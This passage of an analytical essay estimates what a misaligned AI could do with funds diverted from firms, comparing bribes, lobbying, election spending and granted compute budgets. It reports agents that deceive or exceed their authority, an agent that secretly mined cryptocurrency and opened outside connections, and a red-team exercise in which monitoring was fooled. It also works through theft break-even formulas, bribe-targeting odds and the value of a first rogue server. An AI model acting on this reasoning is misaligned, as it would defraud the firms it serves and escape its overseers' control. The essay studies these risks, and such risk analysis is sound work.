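For $35,000, Pelton told the Soviet Union about a secret American operation to tap its undersea cables. Abouammo's case is closer to what a misaligned AI might want, because he worked for a technology company and looked up information about users for a Saudi official. At $30,000 of usable money per firm, an AI would have to divert funds from about seven mid-sized firms for a year to pay as much as Abouammo received.

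These cases are a biased sample of what betrayal costs, because they include only people who were caught. A careful spy on a high retainer may never appear in court. The sums are also only those that prosecutors could prove. Money was often only part of the motive, alongside resentment, ideology or a wish to feel important. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, found that 80% of American spies since 1990 had received no payment. Some spied out of conviction, and others were arrested before any money changed hands. A low payment therefore doesn't mean that a stranger could have bought the same person for the same amount.

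The list also leaves out everyone who refused. In 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, offered an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested Kriuchkov. A Navy petty officer accepted $15,000, but engineers at leading AI companies earn far more than sailors do, so the cheapest cases are a poor guide to what bribing an engineer would cost.

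Refusals may matter more than the price. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time. Each accepts with probability a, and anyone who refuses reports the offer with probability r. The chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is

a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × r)

An AI that offers bribes to one person at a time has about a 9% chance of finding someone who accepts before anyone reports it, if one person in 50 would accept and one refusal in five leads to a report. If the AI chooses its targets well enough that one in five would accept, the chance rises to 56%. A larger bribe helps only if it makes people more likely to accept, and an unusually large offer may make some people more suspicious.

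One set of bribery records is less affected by this bias, because the man who paid the bribes kept it. Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s and bribed politicians, judges and the owners of television channels. He asked for receipts and filmed many of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses this evidence to compare the bribes. A television owner typically received about 100 times as much as a politician, who received slightly more than a judge. Bribing the opposition politicians cost less than $300,000 a month in total, while bribing the television channels cost more than $3 million.

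On those figures, $15 million a year would have paid for the politicians four times over. But Montesinos bribed them on behalf of a government that could also give them jobs, protect them or ruin them. An anonymous buyer with the same cash would have had much less to offer. Even Montesinos lost power in 2000, after a channel he hadn't bought broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman.

### What companies and governments pay for influence

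Organisations legally spent about $5.3 billion on US federal lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. The Hilltop (2026) reported that 15,768 organisations took part, so the average was about $336,000.

AI companies spend much more than that. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That averages $2.5 million per company, or $10 million a year at the same rate. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The $15 million that an AI might get from 500 firms would pay for 18 months of lobbying at the three companies' average rate, and equals about 0.3% of the national total. Lobbyists must also register and name their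 clients, so the AI would need a client that would still seem legitimate if questioned.

Groups trying to influence elections spend larger sums in a shorter time. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks opposed each other over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose big donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. According to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. That is about $1.2 million a seat.

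One very expensive contest raises the average. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, or 42% of the $50.7 million they put into primaries. Stan's figures for the race are somewhat higher: more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. To be a major participant in that primary, an AI would have to spend what it diverted from hundreds of firms in a year.

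AI was also only one of many industries spending on these midterms. Corporations spent a record $646 million on federal politics, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*.

Covert influence is cheaper. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 election. According to a 2018 US indictment, the wider project's monthly budget was more than $1.25 million by September 2016, or about $15 million a year. The project also targeted people in Russia and other countries, so the American part cost less. The agency spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements over two years. Much of the budget presumably paid people to write posts, which AI agents can now do for a small fraction of the cost. A similar operation today might therefore need much less than $15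 million, although its fake accounts would still have to get past the platforms' defences.

### Whether political money buys the outcome

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) takes up a puzzle raised by the economist Gordon Tullock. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. If donations could buy a share of that money cheaply, companies should have kept giving more until the return was no better than on any other investment, but they gave far less than that.

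The three researchers concluded that most political giving isn't an investment. Most of the money came from individuals, mainly in modest amounts, and people gave more as their incomes rose, much as they spend more on other things they enjoy. The researchers also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether donations change how members of Congress vote. In about three cases out of four, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes away from what donors wanted. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, which can be mistaken for influence.

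Later work found influence that studies of votes would miss. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment with a political group that was asking 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices that the attendees would be donors, and told others only that they would be local constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they were told the attendees were donors. A meeting gives a donor a chance to shape the details of a bill before anyone votes.

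*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) suggests another reason why small donations might mislead. A group can influence a politician by threatening to fund an opponent. If the threat works, the group never has to spend the money, so it doesn't appear in the records. For the threat to work, though, the politician has to know who is making it and believe that they have the funds. That would be hard for an AI hiding the origin of its money.

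Lobbying can also pay well while having little effect on policy. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but that its average return was still above 130%. This is possible when the stakes are large. If a bill is worth $1 billion to a company, and $10 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 2.3 percentage points, the expected gain is $23 million, a return of 130%, even though the lobbying probably won't change the outcome. A company that lobbies on many such bills can profit overall, but an AI that needed one particular law to fail could not rely on such a small effect.

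Persuading voters is even less reliable. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. These tested letters, phone calls, visits and advertising, usually by contacting randomly chosen voters and comparing them with the rest. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes had an effect, but it usually faded before people voted. Effects were larger in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party.

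Later evidence is slightly more favorable to political advertising. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports that 49 political advertisements, tested on about 34,000 people, moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) reports that television advertising does shift votes, and does so more in lower-level races than in presidential ones. This fits the earlier exception for primaries, since both findings suggest that money matters most when voters know little about the candidates. An AI would get more votes for its money in an obscure contest than in a famous one, but winning obscure offices brings less power.

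The results of the 2026 midterms are consistent with political spending having weak effects. Leading the Future's two affiliated super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, more than they spent on any other competitive general election, and she lost. Most Republicans backed by either side lost. In New York, the candidate Leading the Future opposed was defeated, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

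These races, however, are poor evidence of what money can do. The two networks often worked against each other, and they chose their races rather than drawing them at random. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Supporting likely winners in safe seats can make a committee look effective when it has changed nothing. That support may also buy some gratitude, which election results don't measure. The results also wouldn't show whether the attack on Bores made other politicians more cautious about regulating AI.

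Russia's covert campaign didn't clearly buy much influence either. Eady and colleagues (2023) matched a survey of American Twitter users with the Internet Research Agency posts they could have seen in 2016. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they were mostly strong Republicans, who needed little persuading. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. They studied only Twitter and couldn't rule out effects through news coverage of the Russian campaign.

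AI may be better at persuasion than the campaigns in these studies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), likely Trump voters talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris. Their preference moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas most voters ignore strangers who want to discuss politics. An AI that already talks to millions of people every day would have less trouble getting them to engage, and it doesn't need diverted funds to reach them.

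### Four sums compared

The table compares four sums, each the amount left to spend after conversion, with the prices of these purchases. The prices are $25 for a small task, $400 an hour for a lawyer and $9 million a year for a staff of 100. For lobbying, the table uses $10 million a year, the average for an AI company in the POGO figures. It uses the $21.3 million spent on the Bores race for the election, and $15 million a year for the covert campaign.

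| Purchase | $100,000 | $1 million | $50 million | $1 billion | Visible legal identity? | Sustained trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks by strangers | 4,000 | 40,000 | 2 million | 40 million | Usually not | No |
| A lawyer's time | 250 hours | 2,500 hours | 125,000 hours | 2.5 million hours | Yes | Some |
| A staff of 100 | 4 days | 6 weeks | 5.6 years | 111 years | Yes | Yes |
| A knowing insider | The cheapest known cases | All the cases above except Ames | Any of them | Any of them | No | Yes |
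| Lobbying like a leading AI company | 4 days | 5 weeks | 5 years | 100 years | Yes | Yes |
| Spending in one House primary | 0.5% of the Bores race | 5% | 2.3 such races | 47 such races | Yes | Some |
| A covert online campaign | 2 days | 3.5 weeks | 3.3 years | 67 years | No | Among its staff |

An AI with secret money would most naturally spend it on small tasks, insiders and covert campaigns, because the buyer doesn't have to appear under a real name. A lack of money rarely limits these activities. An AI with $100,000 could pay for more small tasks than RentAHuman had on offer in May, and could match what several spies received, but it would still have to find a person with the right access who was willing to help and keep quiet.

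With $50 million, an AI could afford a staff and a serious lobbying operation for several years. It would need a company to employ the staff, and directors and lobbyists willing to be publicly associated with it. Those people could redirect the money or report the AI, and the more they achieved in public, the more closely journalists and opponents would look at who was paying them.

A billion dollars is about 19% of all federal lobbying spending in 2025 and more than 12 times what the AI super PACs spent on the midterms. Anyone who spent that much on American politics in a year or two would become widely known for it. Journalists were naming Leading the Future's main donors well before it had spent $100 million.

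## What AI systems are already allowed to spend and direct

The $15 million a year that an AI might divert from 500 firms is small next to what people already let software spend openly. Advertisers alone spend tens of billions of dollars a year through automated systems. A granted budget is money an AI commits without a person approving each step, but figures about AI and money often combine it with money people spend on AI and money people spend following an AI's advice.

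### Money spent on AI, and on its advice

Customers were paying Anthropic at a rate of $65 billion a year in July 2026, and OpenAI at a rate of more than $40 billion in August, according to Financial Times figures quoted in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). About 6,000 of Anthropic's customers spend at least $100,000 a year. This revenue gives some indication of how much work people give to AI, but the AI can't spend it. Customers pay the developer, whose managers decide what to do with the money.

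The effect of AI advice on spending is harder to measure. The software company Salesforce estimated that AI influenced $67 billion of online sales in Cyber Week 2025, the shopping week around Black Friday, or about a fifth of the total. That figure is generous, since it includes purchases in which AI only recommended a product, and Salesforce sells the kind of software it was measuring. In most of these sales, a shopper still decided to pay.

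An adviser can influence spending without holding any money. If AI systems had steered 1% of those purchases to a seller they favoured, they would have redirected $670 million in a week. The seller would have received all of that money, though, so a misaligned AI would gain only if the seller then did something useful for it.

### Money that software commits on its own

The best-documented budgets given to AI systems are in advertising. In October 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $60 billion a year through the company's fully automated tools. That was roughly 30% of Meta's advertising revenue at the time, and the sum has probably grown since. An advertiser sets a goal and a total budget, and the software decides who sees the advertisement, where it appears and how much to bid for each showing, far too quickly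 for a person to approve each bid.

That is 4,000 times the $15 million, but it would be nearly useless to an AI that wanted power, because it can buy only advertising on Meta's services and all of it goes to Meta. The software that spends it is also mostly models that predict clicks and purchases, which couldn't plan to rent a server even if the budget allowed it.

Algorithms also carry out more than half of US share trading, by most estimates, though many follow fixed rules or narrow statistical models. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. A company can evidently lose control of a program's very large budget for most of an hour. However, the program did not keep the money, which went to the other parties to the trades.

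General-purpose models, which could in principle make plans of their own, have openly traded much smaller sums. In late 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a public contest called Alpha Arena. Four of the six lost money. Private firms may give such models more, but they rarely publish the amounts.

Companies have let AI systems negotiate purchases more readily than pay for them. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which a chatbot bargained with suppliers over discounts and payment terms. It reached agreement with 64% of them and saved Walmart 1.5% on average. Walmart's staff had decided in advance which terms the chatbot could accept. AI agents with company payment cards can also complete purchases, but only within limits the company sets.

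So far, people have given the largest budgets to narrow systems and much smaller ones to agents that might be able to misuse them. The big exception is computing.

### Computing inside AI companies

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The $15 million in diverted funds would pay for about 900 agents of the invented frontier model. At the same cost per agent, 30,000 would cost about $500 million a year, not counting the processors they use for experiments. Anthropic's real costs may be quite different, but even a large error in this estimate would leave them well above $15 million.

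Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month under human supervision, up from about 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work and didn't operate fully autonomously in any of the work Anthropic measured.

The 26% is a share of work, not money. An agent leading research may choose which experiments to run while a person decides how many processors it gets, so multiplying the company's computing bill by 26% would overstate what Claude controls. Anthropic also relied on its own models to rate the work. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures.

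OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reported that it had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. According to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been growing at that rate. Six months of doubling would multiply it by 64, so the trend can't last long, but even a few more months of it would matter.

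In one Anthropic experiment, nine Claude agents worked on a research project for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 an hour, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents received this openly for a single project, and it is six times the $3,000 of usable money a year that an AI might get from a mid-sized firm on the low estimate.

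| What people provide | Size | Who or what approves each step | Use to a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to Anthropic and OpenAI | More than $105 billion a year | Customers and managers | None directly |
| Online sales that AI influenced | $67 billion in one week | Shoppers | Favouring a seller |
| Meta's automated advertising | More than $60 billion a year | Nobody | Very little outside advertising |
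| Alpha Arena | $60,000 | Nobody | Trading within the contest |
| Agents on Anthropic's main platform | About 30,000 at a time | Screening software | Computing it could use directly |

The agents at Anthropic produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct in conversation, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building software tools that do part of the supervising.

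Software also screens every agent action on the main platform before it happens. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. The low rate could mean that agents rarely tried anything forbidden, or that the screening missed most of what they tried.

### What the working week says about autonomy

Among companies in general, most of which don't develop AI, the weekend drop in AI use has become steeper. Stevens found that Sunday's share of the tokens used each week by customers of the payments company Ramp fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. If agents were working round the clock with nobody directing them, weekend use should have risen.

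A little algebra turns the Sunday figure into a limit. Suppose a share a of all tokens comes from agents that work at the same rate every day, so that a seventh of their use falls on a Sunday. The rest follows people's habits, with a share h on Sundays. Then

**Sunday's share = a ÷ 7 + (1 − a) × h**

If people did nothing on Sundays, h would be zero and a would be 44%, the most that round-the-clock agents could account for in the third quarter. If h were a more realistic 4%, agents would account for about 22%. They would account for none if people's use of AI followed card transactions exactly. The same upper limit was 69% for late 2025, so Ramp's data are good evidence against a rapid shift to agents that never stop.

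These shares are weaker evidence about supervision. An employee who starts 20 agents on a Tuesday morning and never reads their work adds only to Tuesday's total. An agent that pays invoices as they arrive will also be busiest on weekdays, when suppliers send them, even if nobody checks the payments. The amount of weekend work may also have grown, since these figures are only shares of the total. If total use had tripled between the two quarters, Sunday use would have nearly doubled despite its smaller share.

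Tokens are also a poor measure of financial authority. An agent may need only a few hundred tokens to approve a $1 million order, but many thousands to fix a small bug. The advertising and trading systems with the largest budgets mostly don't buy tokens, and the AI companies' internal agents run on the companies' own models. Ramp's figures would therefore include little from either group, so they mainly describe ordinary businesses.

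### What agents could do with the access they have

A misaligned AI inside an AI company might not need money to start a rogue deployment, since it could use processors the company already pays for. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored the models. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

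"Robust" here means able to withstand the company's efforts to find the agents and shut them down. METR explained in its later *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do. An AI would need the same skills to keep diverted funds hidden.

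Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent that cheats to complete a task may well misuse a budget too, though probably to get the task done rather than to build up savings.

METR also tested the safeguards by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR judged that a model would find it very hard to do the same, because the best models had to reason in words to solve hard problems, and monitors can read those words.

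There are reasons to treat this assessment as provisional. The companies could withdraw from it without anyone announcing it, and could remove private information from the public version. METR acknowledged that wanting to keep good relations with the companies affected some of its choices. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the assessment is now nine months old.

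During its training, the agent ROME diverted computing it had been granted for other work and used it to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* reports that the agent set off security alerts at irregular intervals over several training runs. It also tried to reach other machines on the internal network and opened a remote connection to a computer outside it, though its tasks required none of this.

The developers complained that the mining took processors away from training and raised their costs, but they didn't publish how much computing power it used or how much money it earned. They responded by building training examples in which an agent faces a similar temptation and behaves safely. ROME didn't need to obtain money to start mining, because its developers had given it a place to run code, with weaker limits than they had assumed, though they also had full authority over the machines.

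### Why granted access might matter more than theft

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways people could lose control of the future, and theft is central to neither. In the first, people ask AI systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profits or recorded crime. The systems get better at improving these numbers, until people can no longer steer towards the harder-to-measure things they care about. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems behave well while doing so earns them more responsibility, and stop once they have enough of it.

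*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if no AI seeks it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI can replace people in those roles, the incentive to serve them weakens. Each company that hands its purchasing to AI may be making a sensible decision, but together these decisions could leave people with little control over what the economy produces. On this account, the largest transfer of resources happens openly, through signed contracts.

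In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024), Buck Shlegeris pointed out that an AI could run without safety measures inside its developer's own data centre or on computers elsewhere. Researchers who debate AI control on forums such as LessWrong disagree about which is more worrying. Some worry more about the data centre because it has the fastest processors, the model's weights and the code for training its successor. Others worry more about escape because the developer can switch off its own data centre but may never find every copy outside it.

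### Purpose-bound, logged and revocable

The main objection to counting granted budgets as power is that an AI can't use them freely. Each budget has a stated purpose, its spending is recorded, and it can be withdrawn. An advertising system given $1 million to sell shoes can't hire a lobbyist. If it starts buying something strange, the advertiser can look up every purchase and close the account the same day. On this view, such a budget shouldn't be added to the money an AI might steal.

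For advertising and trading, that objection is close to decisive. It is weaker for computing, because a processor that can run an approved experiment can usually run an unapproved one. Research agents at an AI company also have broad purposes, such as improving a model, so many uses of computing would look legitimate. An agent might pick experiments that also suit its own aims without making any purchase that broke the rules.

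Records help only if somebody examines them. A complete log of 30,000 agents is too long for people to read, and a copy of the same model may share the flaw it is supposed to find. Still, investigators can return to a log once they have a reason to, as ROME's developers did, whereas they often can't trace cash that has left the firm.

An AI's budget also becomes harder to revoke as people come to depend on the AI. A company can easily cancel an AI's card in its first month. If it has since laid off its purchasing staff and let the AI manage 2,000 supplier contracts, cancelling the card may stop its factories. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, a company that gives up AI alone may also lose ground to rivals that keep it. This is a real concern for the coming years, but few firms are in that position today, when most AI use still stops at weekends.

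### How many supervised dollars one unsupervised dollar must be worth

A diverted dollar has none of these restrictions, so a misaligned AI would value it more than a supervised one. How much more decides whether stealing makes sense. Let w be the number of supervised dollars that one unsupervised dollar is worth to the AI. Let D be the usable sum it could get by diverting funds, G the granted budget it would otherwise go on directing, and q the chance that exposure costs it that budget. Diversion gains the AI w × D and costs it q × G on average, so theft competes only if

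**w ≥ q × G ÷ D**

The table applies this to four invented cases. In each, the AI diverts funds for one year and would lose two years of its granted budget if people found out.

| Position of the AI | Granted budget at stake | Usable sum | Chance of exposure | Supervised dollars one unsupervised dollar must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a payment card at a mid-sized firm | $500,000 | $3,000 | 10% | 17 |
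| Purchasing agent at a mid-sized firm | $10 million | $30,000 | 56% | 187 |
| The same purchasing agent at 500 firms | $5 billion | $15 million | Nearly 100% | 333 |
| Research agents at an AI company | $2 billion | $1 million of computing | 5% | 100 |

The usable sums in the first three rows are the earlier estimates, and the 56% is the share of frauds in the ACFE's data that victims discovered within a year. The budgets and the other chances are guesses. The third row favors theft by assuming the AI collects the full $15 million, even though the developer would probably shut it down before the year ended.

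Whether an unsupervised dollar is worth that much depends on how much of its granted budget the AI can use for its own aims while still appearing to do its job. If a share v of each supervised dollar serves those aims, one unsupervised dollar is worth 1 ÷ v supervised ones, or 100 if v is 1%. At that rate, theft would be worthwhile for the agent with the card, which has little to lose, and would roughly break even for the research agents. It wouldn't be worthwhile for the purchasing agent, whether at one firm or 500.

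Whether theft is worthwhile for an AI depends heavily on v, which nobody has measured. If v is 0.1%, an unsupervised dollar is worth 1,000 supervised ones and theft is worthwhile in all four cases, but if v is 10%, it is worth only ten and theft is worthwhile in none. For an AI that buys office supplies, v is probably near the low end of this range, since hardly anything it buys would help it gain power. For research agents that help to train the next model, v may be near the high end or above it. If they could pass their aims on to that model, the computing they already direct would be worth more to them than almost anything they could buy with stolen money.

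## When a small sum could be worth the risk

A small sum could give an AI more power than the estimates so far suggest. They count only what the money would buy straight away, and the $3,000 to $30,000 a year that an AI might keep from one mid-sized firm would buy very little. But people have built fortunes from small stakes, and one cheap purchase can sometimes make many others possible. An AI that expected to lose its position anyway might also steal for a gain that an AI with a secure position would ignore.

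### How long growth would take

If an AI invested a stake and reinvested everything it earned, it would reach a target after

**years to target = ln(target ÷ stake) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a growth rate of 0.2 means 20% a year. The table gives the time needed to reach $1 billion. The first stake is the middle estimate of what an AI could keep in a year from one mid-sized firm, and the last is the middle estimate for 500 such firms.

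| Stake | 20% a year | 100% a year (doubling) | 900% a year (tenfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 57 years | 15 years | 4.5 years |
| $1 million | 38 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| $15 million | 23 years | 6 years | 1.8 years |

Even at 20% a year, a return that would make a human investor famous if sustained for decades, $15 million takes 23 years to become $1 billion. Few AI models stay in use for more than a year or two, so growth this slow doesn't make a small theft worth the risk.

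An AI that could grow money quickly would not need to steal it. If it could multiply its money by ten every year, it would need only $1,000 to reach $1 billion in six years, and it could probably earn that $1,000 honestly. It could also show its results to investors, who would give it far more than it could steal. Its skill at making money would be scarcer than starting capital. Stealing would risk a very profitable position to get a head start.

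That head start has some value. If money grows tenfold each year, starting with $15 million instead of $30,000 saves 2.7 years, which is a long time in AI development. But growth that fast couldn't last. It would turn $1 million into $1 trillion in six years, and an investor would run out of good opportunities long before that.

A small theft could make more difference at the start, because an AI outside human control has bills to pay. If it paid them at the end of each year, its savings would grow only if

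**stake × growth rate > yearly costs**

One H100 costs about $25,800 a year to rent. To pay that from its returns and still grow its stake, an AI would need to start with more than $129,000 if it earned 20% a year, $25,800 at 100%, or about $2,900 at 900%. An AI that could double its money every year would use up a stake of $3,000 but could slowly build on one of $30,000. Its survival might depend on the money it could divert from one mid-sized firm.

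### Whether today's models can make money grow

The best-known test of this ability is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, and deal with late deliveries and demands for refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, 31 times the amount it started with.

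That rate wouldn't hold for larger sums, because a vending machine can sell only so many drinks. A model with $1 million would have earned little more than a model with $500, though the growth formula would turn $1 million into $1 billion in two years at that rate. The profit is more like a wage than a return on investment. The models also didn't pay for their own computing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year cost $810 in fees for Astra, so Astra couldn't have paid for itself out of the original $500. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and cost $104 in fees.

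Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, around four times Astra's result, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another simulation, *AutoVend* (2026), models managed a network of machines, and every restocking visit cost money. Four of the five models did worse than simple stock-control rules.

Anthropic has tried the same thing with a real shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran the shop. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that Claudius made too many mistakes to run it successfully. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for almost nothing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, Anthropic largely eliminated the loss-making weeks,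 although customers could still manipulate the AI. The shop had customers in the same building, which a rogue AI starting a business wouldn't have.

The results are worse where models have to find customers themselves. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business began with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, or 18% of their starting money, not counting the cost of computing. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, losing an average of $89 per business, because it did very little and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business.

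A 77-hour test is hard on any new business because it includes the startup costs but almost none of the later sales. Andon Labs also banned unsolicited messages to customers. A rogue AI could ignore that rule, but doing so may not help much. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models had $300 each, 72 hours and few restrictions. They sent 2,797 spam emails and had no revenue. They spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing, so computing alone cost more than the $2,100 they had in total at the start.

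If a business loses money, more starting capital only delays its failure. Today's models would probably spend diverted funds faster than they replaced them, at least if they had to start a business from nothing. This may change soon, since the record on Vending-Bench 2 has been rising by about $820 a month. But a model that could make a steady profit in Andon Labs' real-money test would have less reason to steal, because it could earn enough to rent an H100.

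### What a first server might be worth

Even if it didn't grow, a small sum could matter if it took an AI past a threshold. An AI that runs only on its developer's machines can lose everything in one shutdown. A first server elsewhere would help far more than a hundredth, because it would give the AI somewhere to keep running afterwards, and perhaps to earn money or start further copies.

The first server an AI rents could be worth far more to it than the rent. Suppose an AI would value a lasting foothold outside human control at $50 million, and a month on one H100 would give it a 1% chance of gaining one. The rent is about $2,150, but the chance is worth $500,000 to the AI, more than 230 times as much. The first human helper might also be worth more than their wages, because a person who can open accounts and pass identity checks makes every later purchase easier.

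This is the best argument for taking small thefts seriously. The AI would need to steal only once, and one payment of $2,150 is harder to notice than a year of monthly payments. Even the low estimate for a mid-sized firm, $3,000 a year after conversion, would cover that payment.

However, the argument works only if money is the one thing the AI lacks. The money would be useless unless the AI had already copied out its weights or found another model that shares its aims, and had a host that would accept it. An AI that had managed all this could probably get a server without diverting $2,150. It might do paid work, persuade a sympathetic person to pay, or break into a server, as the models in Air and colleagues' replication tests did when told to.

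The threshold is also much higher for large models. The hypothetical frontier model needs 160 H100s, which cost about $345,000 a month. If an AI diverted $30,000 a year from each mid-sized firm, it would need a year's money from about a dozen firms to pay for one month. If it raised only half of that, it would have taken most of the risk and still couldn't run.

### When theft is worth the risk

Let q be the probability of exposure, V the value of the diverted sum to the AI, and L what the AI would lose through exposure. If exposure also costs it the money, theft pays only if

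**(1 − q) × V > q × L**

V and L can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. If q is 5% and L is 100, V must exceed about 5.3, so the theft must be worth more than about a twentieth of what the AI stands to lose.

| Probability of exposure | V needed if L is 100 | V needed if L is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 |
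| 90% | 900 | 90 |

The probability should be calculated for the whole plan. If each monthly payment carries a 5% risk, the risk over a year is 46%, and the 12 payments together must be worth more than 85, or about seven each, compared with 5.3 for a single payment. If the first payment buys the server that matters and the others only add to savings, the AI would do best to stop after the first.

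A large granted budget raises L, because an AI caught stealing would lose whatever part of that budget serves its own aims. In the earlier examples, where that part was 1%, theft was worthwhile for the agent with a payment card but not for the purchasing agent, which had 20 times as much to lose.

Trusting an AI with more money may make it less likely to steal small amounts, because it has more to lose. This is only mildly reassuring, since a larger budget also increases how much the AI could steal at once. An AI that passes up $3,000 might be waiting for a chance to take far more.

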